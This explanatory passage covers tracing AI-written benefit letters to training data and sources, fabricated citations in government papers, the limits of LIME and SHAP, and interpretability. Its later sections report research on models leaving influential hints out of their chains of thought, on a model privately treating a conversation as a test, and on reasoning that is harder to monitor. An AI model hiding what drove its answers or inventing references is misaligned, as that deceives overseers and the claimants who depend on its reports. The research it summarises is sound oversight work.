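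Public rules are also hard to trace to a source because many documents repeat them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When only one document stated each fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, fewer than 10% of the 50 documents TRAK ranked highest were correct. The corresponding figures for EK-FAC, another attribution method, were 70% and 45%.

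Yu and colleagues trace much of this failure to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, so averaging over all the tokens weakens their signal. The standard loss makes this worse because it multiplies the signal from each token by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its signal. When Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of the right documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In a separate retraining test, removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest cut the model's accuracy on the facts by 46%, compared with 30% without the changes. They tested only one-token answers, and they still advise caution in high-stakes uses.

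### Searching the training data for matching text

OLMoTrace, the system that Liu and colleagues built, avoids gradients altogether and searches the training data for the model's exact words. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data, stays within one sentence and is not part of a longer match.
2. Keep the stretches least likely to arise by chance, judged by how common their tokens are. It keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the reply.
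3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the prompt and reply.

The speed comes from an index called a suffix array. A suffix is all the text from a given position to the end. The index sorts the suffixes in dictionary order, so passages that begin the same way are next to each other. A search that halves the list at each step needs about 42 steps to locate a passage among 4.6 trillion positions.

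To find the longest match starting at a given word, OLMoTrace searches a sorted index of the training data for the whole remainder of the reply. The training data almost never contain that exact text, but one of the two entries on either side of where it would appear must share the longest possible opening with it. OLMoTrace therefore needs only one search per starting position. In a test on 98 conversations, it took an average of 4.46 seconds for replies of about 458 tokens.

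Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match in the training data as the cause of the output or as evidence for it. In one example, the model solves a competition problem and writes a line of arithmetic ending in 210. The same line appears in its training data, but the model could have either copied it or worked it out. A match with a long, unusual passage is better evidence of copying than a match with a stock phrase like "your gross monthly income", but neither kind of match shows that the statement is true. In the San Diego case, the sentence "The limit for one person is $1,354" could match an official document exactly and still give the wrong limit for the man's household.

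The search can also miss a real source when the model changes the source's wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Every new name broke a match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the system scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a standard ranking measure.

### What vendors disclose

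All these methods need access to the training data, and gradient methods need the weights as well. An agency that uses a closed model usually has neither. It can type the opening of a document and see whether the model continues it word for word. A match would suggest that the document was in the training data, but the agency learns little if there is no match.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which an American county can also read. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to cover every stage of training, name large public datasets and describe their other sources. For text collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies may instead list the top 5% or the top 1,000.

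The summaries don't have to identify individual works or give the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of data only in three very broad ranges. Providers can describe private datasets in general terms unless the datasets are publicly known. The list of domains is also coarse. An entry for "ca.gov" would cover most of California's state agencies, so it would not show whether the model was trained on the food assistance handbook or which year's income limits were in the training data.

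The duty applies to models released since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission will not check whether a provider used a particular work. An agency that needs more detail has to negotiate for it or choose a model with published training data, such as OLMo.

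### Whether retrieved documents are enough

An agency may reply that it doesn't need to trace a letter to the training data if the system fetches the pay records and the table of limits, and the letter ties every factual claim to one of them. Matlin and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the training data that shaped the model's behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support its output. American courts review the record that an agency had before it, so they need the corroborative kind. For the figures in the San Diego letter, the agency's reply seems right, provided the cited documents support the claims.

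Retrieving a source may not settle how the model interprets a rule. Suppose the system retrieves a table that gives the limit of $2,082 for "gross income" but does not define the term. The model must then rely on its training to decide whether unemployment benefit counts. The agency can reduce this reliance by retrieving the definition and requiring the letter to cite it. But if the definition does not clearly cover an unusual payment, the model still has to choose an interpretation. Training-data attribution could at best show which documents made that interpretation more likely. Testing the model on cases with known answers would be a better way for the agency to find out whether it interprets the rule correctly.

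Omissions are harder to notice because there is no sentence to check. Federal rules exempt households with an elderly or disabled member from the gross income test. If the system fails to retrieve that exemption, it could refuse a disabled applicant in a letter where every statement has a correct source. OLMoTrace would have no text to match for the missing exemption. An influence function could in principle trace the low probability of mentioning it, but none of the experiments above attempted this. Checking each refusal against a list of points it must address would catch the mistake without any knowledge of the training data.

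## Citations to documents, and false ones in government papers

When an official letter cites a source, a reader may assume that the source exists, that it supports the statement, and that the statement came from it. A language model can produce a citation that looks normal even when any of these assumptions is false. In the government papers that have caused scandals so far, the most common failure was citing an article that did not exist.

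Suppose the San Diego letter gives the income limit as $2,082 and cites a table in the state handbook. The citation passes the test of existence if the handbook contains that table, and the test of support if the table gives $2,082 for this type of household in those months. It is faithful if the table led the model to write $2,082. The model might instead have copied the figure from an old letter in the prompt and added the table because letters of this kind usually cite one. The citation would then pass the first two tests but not be faithful. If the model used the table but read the wrong row and wrote $1,354, the citation would be faithful but the table would not support the figure.

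### Why models invent references

A model without retrieval cannot look up references, so it generates them one token at a time, like any other text. It has learned that a surname, year, title and journal appear in that order, and which names and journals go with which subjects. The training data repeat the reference for a famous article so often that the correct continuation has a probability close to one. For an obscure article, the model may have learned only that the author works on contraception and that five journals publish most research on it. It then spreads its probability over the five journals, and the program picks one. Greedy decoding would pick the most likely journal even if its probability were only 30%.

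Small error rates in the parts of a reference also compound. If a reference has six parts and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole reference is right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Wrong references still look convincing because every part is typical of real ones.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fabricates more references on obscure topics (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models*). They had it write six literature reviews, and 35 of the 176 references did not exist. The fabricated share was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less. Of the 141 references to real articles, 64 contained errors. GPT-4o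 is now an old model, so the difference between topics is more informative than the overall rate.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for this pattern. It concerns facts that follow no rule, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of those facts appear only once in the training data, a model that has been through only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of all such facts wrong.

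A model can avoid such errors by declining to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this. These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" would. If benchmarks deducted three points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average, so guessing would beat "I don't know" only when p was above 75%.

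Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

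These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on about 12% of all questions. One that answers only 40% correctly but guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong on about 7%. The questions ask for facts rather than references, so the rates are only a rough guide to how often a model would invent an article.

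### How retrieval attaches citations

Retrieval gives the model real documents to cite. A typical system works in five steps:

1. A program cuts the office's documents into passages of a few hundred words and stores each with its title, its date and a label.
2. A smaller model, called an embedding model, converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
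3. When a caseworker asks a question, the program converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the closest lists. Many systems also search for matching words.
4. The program puts the best few passages in the prompt with their labels, and adds an instruction to write a label after each claim.
5. The model writes the answer, including the labels, and the program turns each label into a link.

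The model predicts labels as it does any other tokens, so it can put the wrong one after "$2,082". But a program can reject any label that was not in the prompt, and constrained decoding can prevent the model from writing such a label. With either safeguard, a system that cites only by label cannot cite a document that doesn't exist.

The search can go wrong before the model writes anything. The tables of income limits for 2020 and 2026 have nearly the same meaning, so the lists of numbers that represent that meaning are also similar, and the program may fetch the table for the wrong year unless it filters by date. If the program separated the table from its heading, the passage may include both $1,354 and $2,082 but not which households each limit covers.

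In some systems, the model writes its answer first, and a program then looks for passages that support it. These citations may be accurate, but they cannot be faithful, because the model was not given the passages when it wrote the answer.

### What a program can check, and what takes judgement

A program can check whether a cited document exists by looking up the reference in a catalogue. For journal articles, the catalogue might be Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers and records the author, title, journal and year. For a county's own collection of documents, the result is conclusive. For the wider literature, a failed search shows only that the catalogue has no such entry, and a person should look further. The program also has to compare every detail, because an invented reference may differ from a real one only in the name of the journal.

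Verbatim quotations are just as easy to test, because the program only has to find the same words in the source. An exact quotation can still mislead, as the handbook's $1,354 limit would in the San Diego letter.

Checking whether a cited document supports a claim usually takes judgement. If a letter paraphrases a regulation, someone has to decide whether the paraphrase keeps the regulation's meaning and whether an exception elsewhere changes the result. A classifier trained to recognise entailment, or a second language model, can estimate the answer, but either may make mistakes. Figures are easier to check, because a program can compare the number in the letter with the number in the table, provided someone has specified which row applies.

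Several tests have found that the sources a model cites often don't support what it says. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues put 800 medical questions to seven models. They compared the answers with the cited sources using an automated checker, whose verdicts doctors reviewed. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something that the sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its individual statements lacked support.

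A whole answer fails more often than a single statement because one unsupported statement makes the whole answer fail. If each of ten statements in a letter has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are supported is about 60%.

A system restricted to reliable documents can still give false answers or cite sources that do not support its answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve from professional legal databases. The tools made one of these errors on 17% to 33% of queries.

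A model with web search may still cite a source that does not exist, because it may write the web address itself. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, gave eight chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Of 200 links from Grok 3, one of the eight, 154 led to error pages.

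These experiments used systems from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably do better. People also misuse real sources. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined dozens of earlier studies and estimated that about 17% of citations in medical articles misrepresent the source, roughly half of them seriously. A fair test of a model would therefore compare its letters with caseworkers' letters, using the same checkers for both.

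### Testing whether a source shaped the statement

To tell whether a citation is faithful, engineers have to remove the document from the prompt and generate the letter again, because even a careful reading of the letter and the source cannot show it. Sampling varies the output, so they need many runs of each version. If the model writes the limit as "$2,082" in 98 of 100 letters with the table in the prompt and in three of 100 without it, the table clearly made the difference. If it writes that figure in 97 of 100 letters without the table, it could evidently get the limit from somewhere else, such as an old letter in the prompt or its training data.

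Changing the figure in the table can reveal more than removing the table. If engineers change the limit to $2,095 and the letter still gives $2,082, the model is not taking the limit from the table.

As with training data, removing one document at a time can miss the effect of two that contain the same fact. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) solves this by removing random sets of passages, recording how probable the original answer remains each time, and fitting a weight for each passage. Suppose passages A and B both state the limit, and the model gives it whenever at least one of them is present. If each passage is included at random in half of the runs, the model gives the limit in every run with A and in half of the runs without it. A and B therefore each get a weight of 0.5. A few dozen runs are usually enough, so this method takes far less computation than tracing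 an output to the training data.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) examined how often a model writes a statement from memory and then attaches a passage that happens to fit. They report in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were unfaithful.

An unfaithful citation matters more for future letters than for one already sent, which anyone can check against the table. A model that cites the table but writes the limit from memory will keep giving the old figure after the county updates the table. Until then, its citations would pass every test of whether the table supports them. Altering the table in a trial run would expose the problem in advance.

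### Hennepin County v. Department of Health and Human Services

In August 2026 an American court dealt with apparently false citations in a dispute about grants. Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010 and set aside $101 million for it in 2026. Most of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to testing new ones. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications under new conditions. Applicants would have to teach abstinence and promote "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Three days later HHS ended nearly all the existing grants. Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington state and two non-profit organisations sued.

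HHS had cited seven articles in the notices. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, searched for them and could not find five of them as cited. Two of the five appeared to be entirely made up. The other three were not in the journals HHS named, although the listed authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere.

According to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs Motion for Stay* (2026), two of those similar articles would not have supported HHS's claims. HHS's first citation was for a point about how adolescents make decisions about sex, but the real article analyses infection rates among adults with multiple partners. The second was for a claim that girls who receive body literacy education are more likely to remain abstinent, but the real article reviews how well various fertility-awareness methods of family planning work. The plaintiffs argued that it was "reasonable to infer"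 that someone had used AI to draft the notices.

In his opinion of 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" for which HHS cited them, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the pattern of errors and did not find that HHS had used AI. He took the counts of two and three from Talmor's declaration, and pointed to no drafts, logs or testimony about how HHS had written the notices. The headline of HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026), in which the judge "finds" that HHS used fake sources, was therefore too strong. HealthDay also reported that HHS did not respond to *The Washington Post*'s request for comment.

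The inference is reasonable, because a model that predicts references without looking them up can be expected to give a real author, an almost correct title and the wrong journal. Careless notes could also explain some of these errors, but are a less likely explanation for articles that never existed. A saved record of the prompts and drafts could have settled the question.

Cooper concluded that the new policy was probably arbitrary and capricious for several reasons, and the citations were only a small part of them. HHS had not defined key terms, such as what it means to "normalize" sexual activity. It had offered no evidence for requiring abstinence programmes everywhere, and had not properly acknowledged how far it was departing from past practice. The citations mattered because they were supposed to support the body literacy requirement, and HHS had itself noted a "near absence" of education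 standards on that subject. The legal problem was the lack of evidence, which would have been the same if a person had invented the articles.

Under the Chenery rule, HHS could not easily have fixed this in court by finding better articles. For the same reason, when HHS's lawyer described the conditions more mildly at the hearing than the notices had, Cooper refused to rely on that description.

Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, granted the plaintiffs' request in part, barring HHS from carrying out the new policy while the case continues. He did not restore the grants that HHS had ended, because it was unclear whether his court had the power to do so or the claim belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. He also cautioned that conclusions reached quickly, without the full administrative record, could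 change.

On 2 September the plaintiffs filed a motion to hold the funds. By 22 September, Georgetown Law's case tracker showed HHS's response and the plaintiffs' reply, but no ruling on the motion and no appeal. A few days later, NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported that about $100 million remained unspent with less than a week of the fiscal year left. About 50 organisations had lost their grants.

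### Other government papers with false references

HHS had faced a similar problem in May 2025, when a commission led by its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that several of the studies it cited did not exist. HealthDay recounts that *The Washington Post* then examined all 522 footnotes and found at least 21 dead links. Some of the web addresses also contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. This marker is better evidence of AI use than anything Cooper cited in the Hennepin case, because a person typing a reference would have no reason to add it.

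Two other cases involved the consulting firm Deloitte. In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report on a system for enforcing welfare rules. It had paid the firm about US$290,000 for the report. A researcher noticed that the report cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment. A program with access to the judgment could have caught the false quotation by searching for it. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that Deloitte admitted using an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service and refunded part of the fee.

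The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page report on its shortage of nurses and doctors. In November 2025 *The Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited invented papers and listed real researchers as authors of some of them. One of the researchers, Gail Tomblin Murphy, said that the paper attributed to her did not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Deloitte replied that it had not used AI to write the report, only to support "a small number of research citations".

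In both cases Deloitte maintained that correcting the references did not affect its findings. If so, the findings did not depend on the false references, and the citations were unfaithful as well as pointing to sources that did not exist. But *The Independent* found that the Canadian report had drawn on invented papers for its conclusions about cost-effectiveness, which would therefore need other evidence.

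In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft national AI policy after the news site News24 reported that the draft's reference list contained academic articles that did not exist. Malatsi said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated references without checking them.

People outside the responsible governments caught the errors in all these papers, and only after publication. Most of the errors they caught were citations to sources that do not exist, which anyone with a search engine can discover. Finding that a real article does not support a claim requires reading it, as the plaintiffs in the Hennepin case did. Citations that do not support their claims are therefore likely to be more common than published scandals suggest.

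A benefit letter gets much less scrutiny than a national policy. Its only outside reader may be someone who has never seen the state handbook and has little time to appeal, so the county has to check the letter before sending it. If the letter cites only documents in the county's own collection, a program can confirm that each document exists, that each quotation is exact and that each figure matches the right table row. A caseworker then has to read only the passages cited for the remaining claims.

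## Why an explanation given afterwards does not prove that a rule was followed

A letter whose citations are all correct can still come from a system that breaks the law in other cases. An explanation of that letter will rarely reveal the problem, because it covers only one decision and the rule applies to every decision the system could make. The explanation may also be wrong. The usual methods for scoring how much each input influenced a model's output give results that depend heavily on technical choices, and a language model's written reasoning often omits things that changed its answer.

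### A hidden rule and a true explanation

Suppose a county's system refuses food assistance to any one-person household with a gross income above $2,082. It also refuses everyone over 60 in one postcode, whatever their income. Nobody wrote that second rule. The system picked it up from old decisions. (To keep the example simple, assume that the income limit applies at every age.)

The county asks why the system refused a 40-year-old man with $2,678.41 a month. The true answer is that his income is over the limit. His age and postcode made no difference, so a perfectly faithful explanation leaves them out, and the forbidden rule stays hidden. What the county has learned and what it needs to know are different statements:

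explanation: the system refused this household because its income exceeds $2,082

constraint: for every household that the system refuses, income exceeds $2,082

An explanation can be true even if the constraint does not hold. A true explanation can also disprove the constraint. If the system refuses a 65-year-old in that postcode who has $1,500 a month, a faithful explanation has to name age and postcode. But someone has to look at such a case. If one refusal in 200 comes from the hidden rule, a reviewer who reads true explanations of 100 randomly chosen refusals has a 61% chance of seeing no sign of it.

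Vandeventer and colleagues object to such explanations for a different reason. An attribution method estimates which inputs mattered. They call this "an inference about the model" and want systems that can return the actual records behind each output. Those records would be better evidence about the 40-year-old's case, but they would not expose the hidden rule either, because the records behind his refusal are a payment report and a statement of his working hours. To find the rule, someone would have to read the system's complete set of rules, if it has one, or test the system on people the rule affects.

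### How LIME and SHAP score the inputs

LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for explaining a single prediction by a model that is too complicated to read. Both change the inputs and record how the output responds. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one case:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, with other incomes, ages and postcodes, or with some words removed if the input is text.
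2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Find the weighted sum of the inputs that best reproduces the model's answers on these copies.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. For the 40-year-old, income gets a large weight, and age gets almost none unless the program varies age widely enough to create copies over 60. ContextCite weights the passages in a prompt in much the same way.

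SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among the players. It starts from a reference person and replaces that person's features with the claimant's, one at a time, crediting each feature with the resulting change in the output. That change can depend on the order of the replacements, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

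The output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Suppose the 40-year-old lives in the affected postcode, and the reference person is a 30-year-old from elsewhere with an income of $1,500 a month. Only switching the income ever changes the output, so income scores 1, and age and postcode each score 0.

The scores change if the reference person is a 65-year-old from elsewhere with $1,500:

| Order of the switches | Income | Age | Postcode |
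|---|---|---|---|
| income, age, postcode | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| income, postcode, age | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| age, income, postcode | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| age, postcode, income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| postcode, income, age | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| postcode, age, income | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

In the last two rows, the postcode is switched first, which creates a 65-year-old in the forbidden postcode. The system refuses this person, so the postcode is credited with the refusal. In the last row, switching the age to 40 then reverses the refusal, and switching the income restores it. The averages add up to 1, the difference between the claimant's result and the reference person's.

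A postcode score of 1/3 is a clue to the hidden rule, but it doesn't show what the rule is. But SHAP usually averages over many reference people. If a tenth of them resemble the 65-year-old and the rest resemble the 30-year-old, the postcode's score drops to about 0.03, which a reviewer could easily dismiss as noise.

Each set of scores is correct for its own reference person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between methods to choices like this one, which users rarely see. Another choice is how to fill in the features that have not been switched yet. The program can take their values from the reference group as they are, which may create unlikely people, such as a 25-year-old with a retirement pension. Or it can use only values that normally occur together with the features already switched. The two approaches agree only if the features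 are statistically independent. Real programs also have to approximate, because 30 features can be combined in more than a billion ways.

### What the scores leave open

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports how 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies described their work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy was a factor in favour of refusal under one method and against it under another. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to another 25 data scientists, 86% either used rules of thumb to choose between them or didn't know how to choose.

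Some of the trouble would remain even if everyone agreed on one method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) proves that any complete and linear method, such as SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This holds for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and for the reference, as they do in the table. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models equal the sums of the scores for each.

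A model with a single input shows how this can happen. Suppose the system approves the reference income of $1,500 and refuses $2,678.41. Completeness requires the score for income to be exactly 1, whatever the system does with other incomes. It might refuse everything above $2,082 or everything above $1,600, or it might approve $2,700. The score therefore doesn't show how much lower the man's income would have had to be for approval. Running the system again with lower incomes can show this, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct queries once it is clear what someone wants to know. These queries also provide the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

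The theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they always do, and later papers sometimes overstate it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. The paper's own theorem, which Caraker and colleagues checked with the proof assistant Lean, is about correlated inputs, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. If two such inputs carry nearly the same information, one training run may lead the model to rely more on income and another to rely more on the ratio. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

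One proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their SHAP scores. Fewer than 1% of rankings then flip, but some inputs are reported as tied. This solves the wrong problem for a government office, because a county that keeps one model unchanged won't see its rankings flip through retraining. European law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so the explanation has to be about the model that decided the case, and an average over 25 models includes 24 that did not.

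Small decisions about data entry can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports the effect of replacing exact ages with age bands without changing the classifier. The predicted class changed for no more than 5.8% of people, but for 45% to 94%, depending on the test, the SHAP score for age changed substantially while the prediction stayed the same. LIME's scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's when the researchers repeated the calculation. These results don't show that SHAP miscalculated, because an age band is a different input from an exact age. But a claimant who reads that age counted heavily against them might have read a different explanation if the office had stored ages in bands.

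### What a model writes about its own reasoning

A language model can also explain its answer in words, and many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps become part of the input for the answer, so they can affect it. But anything in the prompt can also affect the answer directly, without appearing in the steps. When training rewards the final answer, as it often does, the reward doesn't depend on whether the steps show what led to that answer.

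In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They biased the prompts given to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or by arranging the worked examples so that the right option was always "A". Accuracy on a set of 13 reasoning tasks fell by up to 36 percentage points. The models' explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the team read mentioned the bias.

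Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic turned this idea into a standard test in 2025. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so an official should not assume that a long, careful-looking account is complete.

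Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, some of them released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included another person's opinion, a sign that the model had already chosen a certain answer, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. In these runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

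The hints that models acknowledged least often included those that a benefits office is most likely to supply by accident. A supervisor's note saying "looks ineligible to me" resembles the hints that gave someone's opinion, which models acknowledged in 53.9% of cases. An earlier draft of the letter resembles the hints about a previous answer, which they acknowledged in 35.5%.

The claimant would see even less, because the letter contains only the final answer, not the chain of thought. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He infers that models recognise the influence and suppress it. That seems too strong, since final answers also leave out a great deal for brevity. In either case, the claimant does not see the omitted influence.

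These percentages are imprecise. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The kind of hint can also affect the rate more than the choice of model does. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but under 2% of helpful ones. All these experiments test whether a model mentions one influence that the researchers planted, so a model that passed every time could still leave out an influence that nobody thought to test, such as the postcode.

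Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can remain highly informative for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation. A caseworker who reads in it that the applicant's unemployment benefit doesn't count has found a mistake worth correcting. But if age doesn't appear there, the caseworker has learned very little about whether age played a part.

### Reading a model's internal activity

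Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on a model's own account by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This has become more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. It adds that, according to OpenAI, the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

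Lindsey works at Anthropic, whose interpretability team long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms completely by splitting it into parts and describing how they interact. The team now focuses on work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. An investigation into one incident, like an appeal against one letter, examines only a single case. Neither team certifies that a model will obey a rule on every prompt.

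*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a new tool that translates a language model's activations into sentences. The method trains two copies of a model together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The reward increases as the rebuilt activations match the originals more closely. Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was treating the conversation as a test, although its text did not mention this. The team confirmed such findings with other methods.

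The tool can also reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model has inferred it from context. A county could use it to check whether an applicant's age appears in the activations while the model decides. Its presence would not prove that age affected the decision, because a model may represent a fact without using it. To test for an effect, engineers would have to change the age and see whether the outcome changed. The descriptions also need checking, because training rewards accurate rebuilding of the activations and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. In principle, training could produce wording that works as a private code between the two copies and misleads a human reader.

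Some researchers are much more optimistic about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons (a network's individual computing units) in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers had long thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because almost no neuron in the last layer of an early image model made sense. Cammarata blames that model's design. He finds that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models are also predictable and can be described concisely. Both works come from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

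Even if he is right, describing the neurons would not be enough to rule out the postcode rule. A description such as "responds to mentions of retirement" generalises from the texts that someone has tried. A proof would have to bound what the neurons do together on every permitted prompt, and verifiers can so far complete that calculation only for much smaller networks. Good descriptions might make the calculation easier by showing which neurons matter for a rule. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute calls many monitoring techniques new and their efficacy and limits "poorly understood".

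### Finding mistakes and contesting decisions

An explanation can help people notice a flaw in a model even if it proves nothing about other cases. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. They showed some of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Results like this are the best support for the claim in *Why Should I Trust You?* that explanations help people see why a classifier should not be trusted.

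In the benefits office, a small, odd score for the postcode might likewise prompt an engineer to submit one application twice, changing only the applicant's age from 59 to 61. If the system approves the first and refuses the second, the engineer has found the rule, whether or not the postcode score was accurate. An explanation used this way only has to be right often enough to be worth following up.

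Claimants, by contrast, use explanations to dispute decisions. The man in San Diego could get an answer at a hearing because his dispute was about one named payment, his unemployment benefit. An explanation that gave income a score of 5/6 would have been much less useful to him because it would not have shown him which payment or rule to dispute.

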